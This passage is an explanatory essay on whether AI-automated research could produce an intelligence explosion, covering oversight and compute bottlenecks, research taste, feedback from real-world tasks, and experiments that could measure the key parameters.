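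Human direction might remain necessary because companies or governments insist on it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight while they are uncertain about alignment (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). If people have to approve every important step, the time they take limits the pace of research, however good the models are.

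*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) studies a case between these extremes, in which people always do some of the research but their share keeps shrinking. An explosion is still possible if AI takes over new kinds of task fast enough and the amount of work each chip does on existing AI tasks also grows fast enough. If AI only gets more efficient, the remaining human tasks limit overall progress. If it only takes over new tasks, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work, so the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

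Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how fast the human share of the work is shrinking. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. New capabilities therefore probably arrive fast enough, with estimated returns of 3.45 against a threshold of 1. The estimate for efficiency is much closer to the threshold, at 1.07 with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew all the uncertain numbers at random 200,000 times, an explosion followed in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to span the published evidence.

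The method also assumes that a task is hard for AI only because it is long. Deciding to abandon a project may take a researcher five minutes, but she may need six months of experience on that project to decide well. METR's tasks include little work that depends on such experience, so the human share may be shrinking more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

A different calculation suggests that the loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To sustain the acceleration, each point must make research about 15% more productive, so that 4.5 points roughly double research productivity. They estimate that each point actually adds about 9%, so 4.5 points raise productivity by only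 about half. The 9% estimate is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

### Where learning on the job enters the equations

None of these equations has a term for how a model acquires its abilities. The level of software can rise because a company replaces one frozen model with a better one, or because a single model keeps learning. The retraining delay slows the loop but need not stop it by itself. Learning within a model affects the result only through f, r and the quality of the research that AI supplies.

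The effect on f is the easiest to see. If choosing experiments requires months of learning on one project, and notes can't replace that, people will keep doing this work. Whether that prevents an explosion depends on how much of the research consists of such work and whether more AI labour can compensate for the reliance on people.

Lower research quality, by contrast, would slow the explosion but not prevent it, provided the handicap stays the same as software improves. Suppose frozen researchers are half as productive as researchers that learn on the job, because they repeat old mistakes and have to reread their notes. Every doubling then takes twice as long. With r at 1.2 and full automation, the calculation reaches infinity after about 18 months instead of nine.

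A growing handicap is more serious. If frozen models lose 13% of their relative productivity each time software doubles, their research input grows only as A^0.8. The condition becomes 0.8 × r > 1, which is not met if r is 1.2. Sceptics could argue that the handicap will grow because harder problems require longer projects and new methods move further from what a model saw in training. Defenders could reply that later models will also write better notes and train faster.

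Past values of r also may not apply to frozen models. Every estimate comes from research by people, who carried what they learned from each project into the next. If frozen models learn less from each failure, the difficulty of finding new ideas may rise faster for them than it did for people, and their r would be lower. But a model can read every paper and experiment log in its field, which no person can do.

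### A fixed number of chips

Computing power can limit research, as human labour can. Suppose research input depends one third on labour and two thirds on computing power for experiments, which is roughly how some researchers interpret OpenAI's 2024 spending. If the number of chips is fixed, even unlimited growth in AI labour counts for only a third as much. An explosion then requires r/3 > 1, or r above 3. Of the efficiency estimates above, only the 60-fold rate gives an r that high once computing power counts as an input.

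The usual reply is that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. Whether it does depends on what researchers need to test. If an experiment only has to train a model as good as GPT-3, it will need fewer chips every year. But if each experiment has to use at least a hundredth of the computing power of the company's largest training run, the company can never run more than a hundred of them with the computing power that run used, however good its software becomes.

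Historical data have not settled which case is closer to the truth. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) analysed spending on labour and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In its basic model, the two are substitutes, so plentiful AI labour could make up for scarce chips. In a version that accounts for the growing size of leading models, they are complements, so scarce chips would hold back research no matter how many AI researchers there were. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in computing power drives algorithmic progress. That model rules out a software-only explosion by assumption, so it isn't evidence against one.

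Some algorithms also work better in larger training runs, as the comparison of the transformer with an older design showed. According to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with its researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson, the transformer and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each token) help only at large scale. Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r, for example from 1.2 to 0.6. Forethought expects an explosion to overcome most other obstacles, but accepts that this one could very plausibly block it.

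Recent experience at Anthropic supports both sides. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The largest training runs were already close to that size in early 2025, according to Eth and Davidson. Models can therefore improve a great deal without larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company can keep its final training runs at the same size while using far more computing power for the experiments that lead up to them, so his account doesn't show how fast software would improve if total computing power stayed fixed.

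Plentiful AI labour could also help a company learn more from each experiment. Eth and Davidson suggest using it to remove bugs before a run starts, stop the run as soon as the answer is clear and analyse every result in depth. They point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Companies could also work on improvements that need few chips, such as better prompts and harnesses, but a loop that relies on harness improvements alone may soon run out of good ones.

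The supply of hardware would probably grow too, because companies spend the revenue from better models on more chips. An intelligence explosion driven by both software and hardware is therefore more likely than one driven by software alone, though the time needed to build chip factories and power plants would limit its pace.

### Taste as a multiplier

Research taste affects how much a laboratory learns from each experiment. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, treats taste in its forecasting model as a multiplier on experiments. In a simple version,

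research input = taste × number of experiments

Taste in choosing experiments is most valuable when chips are scarce, because a laboratory limited to 100 experiments a month can still double its research input by choosing ones that are twice as informative.

Some forecasters think research taste alone could set off an explosion, which they call a "Tastularity". They guess that the best researchers learn perhaps ten times as much per experiment as those at the 90th percentile, although the two groups have similar experience and brains of almost the same size. If such small differences in the brain have such large effects, human taste is probably far from a natural limit. AI research could then produce models with better taste, which would find further improvements with fewer experiments.

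Suppose the number of experiments in the equation is fixed and taste grows as A^s. Growth then speeds up if s × r is above 1. With r at 1.2, this requires taste to become almost 1.8 times as good with each doubling of software. Taste can improve more slowly if experiments also get cheaper. One guess is that AI's research output grows as software to the power of 1.3 instead of 1, partly because taste improves as well. With r at 0.8, that would produce a very slow explosion instead of a fizzle, since 1.3 × 0.8 is 1.04.

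The argument gives good reason to think that taste can rise well above the human level, but not that it will rise quickly enough, because it doesn't show how much research each improvement takes. Some of the difference between researchers may also come from luck, better colleagues or more computing power rather than taste.

Frozen models could acquire taste if developers trained them to predict the results of many thousands of experiments, more than any person could study. The prediction experiments described earlier suggest this works for small tests. The shadow evaluations are less encouraging because the agents dropped good ideas early. More experiments would not have helped those agents much without better judgement about what the results meant.

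### Does the loop need problems from outside?

AI companies can automate research without knowing whether the resulting models are useful for anything else. Tom Reed argues that a loop inside a data centre would run out of real problems to learn from (Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*). The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. His argument has four main steps:

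1. Models get good at tasks that they have practised, and the ability doesn't spread far to other tasks.
2. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the work itself. Learning from it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games.
3. Simulations can't fill the gap, because automated researchers can't judge success at a job they don't understand. Some information, such as what customers will prefer, doesn't exist until someone offers them a product.
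4. An isolated system would therefore improve its test scores without becoming better at real work.

Reed notes that software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the code changes that an automatic grader accepted in one popular test. He also doubts that isolated AI researchers could design a good method of continual learning, since they would have no varied set of real problems to test it on. He cites Patel's idea of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which models have to work throughout the economy to keep improving. On this view, learning on the job drives the explosion, and a company can't do all of that learning in private.

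Forethought replies that a learning algorithm can generalise more widely than the networks it trains. AlphaZero's algorithm can train a network to master chess or Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robots. A company could develop a learning method on coding and mathematics, then test it on very different digital tasks, such as a video game or accounting software. A method that worked on all of them would probably work outside the data centre too. It would still need data from real jobs, but far less than today's methods do.

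Forethought thinks gathering those data need not take long. If a thousand people in one job recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. Forethought takes seriously the possibility that many companies might refuse to share such records with an AI developer. But it expects most to agree eventually if the terms protect their business, because those that refused would fall behind competitors that used AI.

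Training data could also run short inside the loop. Developers now improve it partly by collecting the work of human experts. Once models are better than those experts, AI will have the harder task of creating better examples than any that exist. Forethought expects this to slow every later step by about the same proportion, as with the "paradigm tax" described earlier. If each doubling takes 50% longer, the nine-month explosion takes about 14 months and still accelerates. That conclusion assumes the extra difficulty stays constant, the same assumption made for the handicap of frozen models.

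Reed's objection is much weaker against the claim that automated research could speed up AI research than against the claim that it would quickly make AI better than people at everything. AI research takes place in the data centre, where a company can train a model with a new method and measure the result, although it must still guard against misleading scores. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction in their equations, where progress in the abilities that feed back into AI research could accelerate without a matching gain in the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy.

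Even within AI research, the feedback may be strong for only some of the work. If AI can improve only the processes behind half the cost of training a model, Amdahl's law means the total cost can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress accelerates for a while and then slows. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new network designs.

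### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

Better measurements of a few quantities would help more than refining the equations further. Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, compared with only 24% for all the other inputs together. Outsiders can't measure the rate of efficiency progress well because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used to train each model.

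OpenAI recently published results showing how well 13 of its models predicted text from the company's own codebase before any reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs and better methods can both reduce the error, so we can't calculate r from these results without knowing how much computing power was used to train each model.

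Experiments could separate these causes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. If teams with more labour but no more chips make little extra progress, computing power is a serious bottleneck. Running the experiment with AI agents instead of people would cost less. Companies could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both, which would be cheaper still but less reliable.

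Other researchers propose retraining models with old and new methods on the same data to find out how much past progress came from better data and how much from better algorithms. Repeating the comparison at several sizes would also show which improvements depend on scale. The largest tests would need as much computing power as a leading company's training runs, so only a few organisations could run them. Some critics would rather directly study the barriers to automating research, including how much data models need and whether they can learn continually.

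A company could also estimate f for its frozen models. It could give similar teams the same computing power but different model generations, and ask each team to improve the training of a small model over three months. Suppose the newer generation represents a doubling in the level of software, and teams that use it make 50% more progress. Then f is about 0.6, because 2^0.6 is about 1.5. The company could then repeat the test with projects of different lengths. If a lack of learning on the job holds frozen models back, f should fall as projects get longer.
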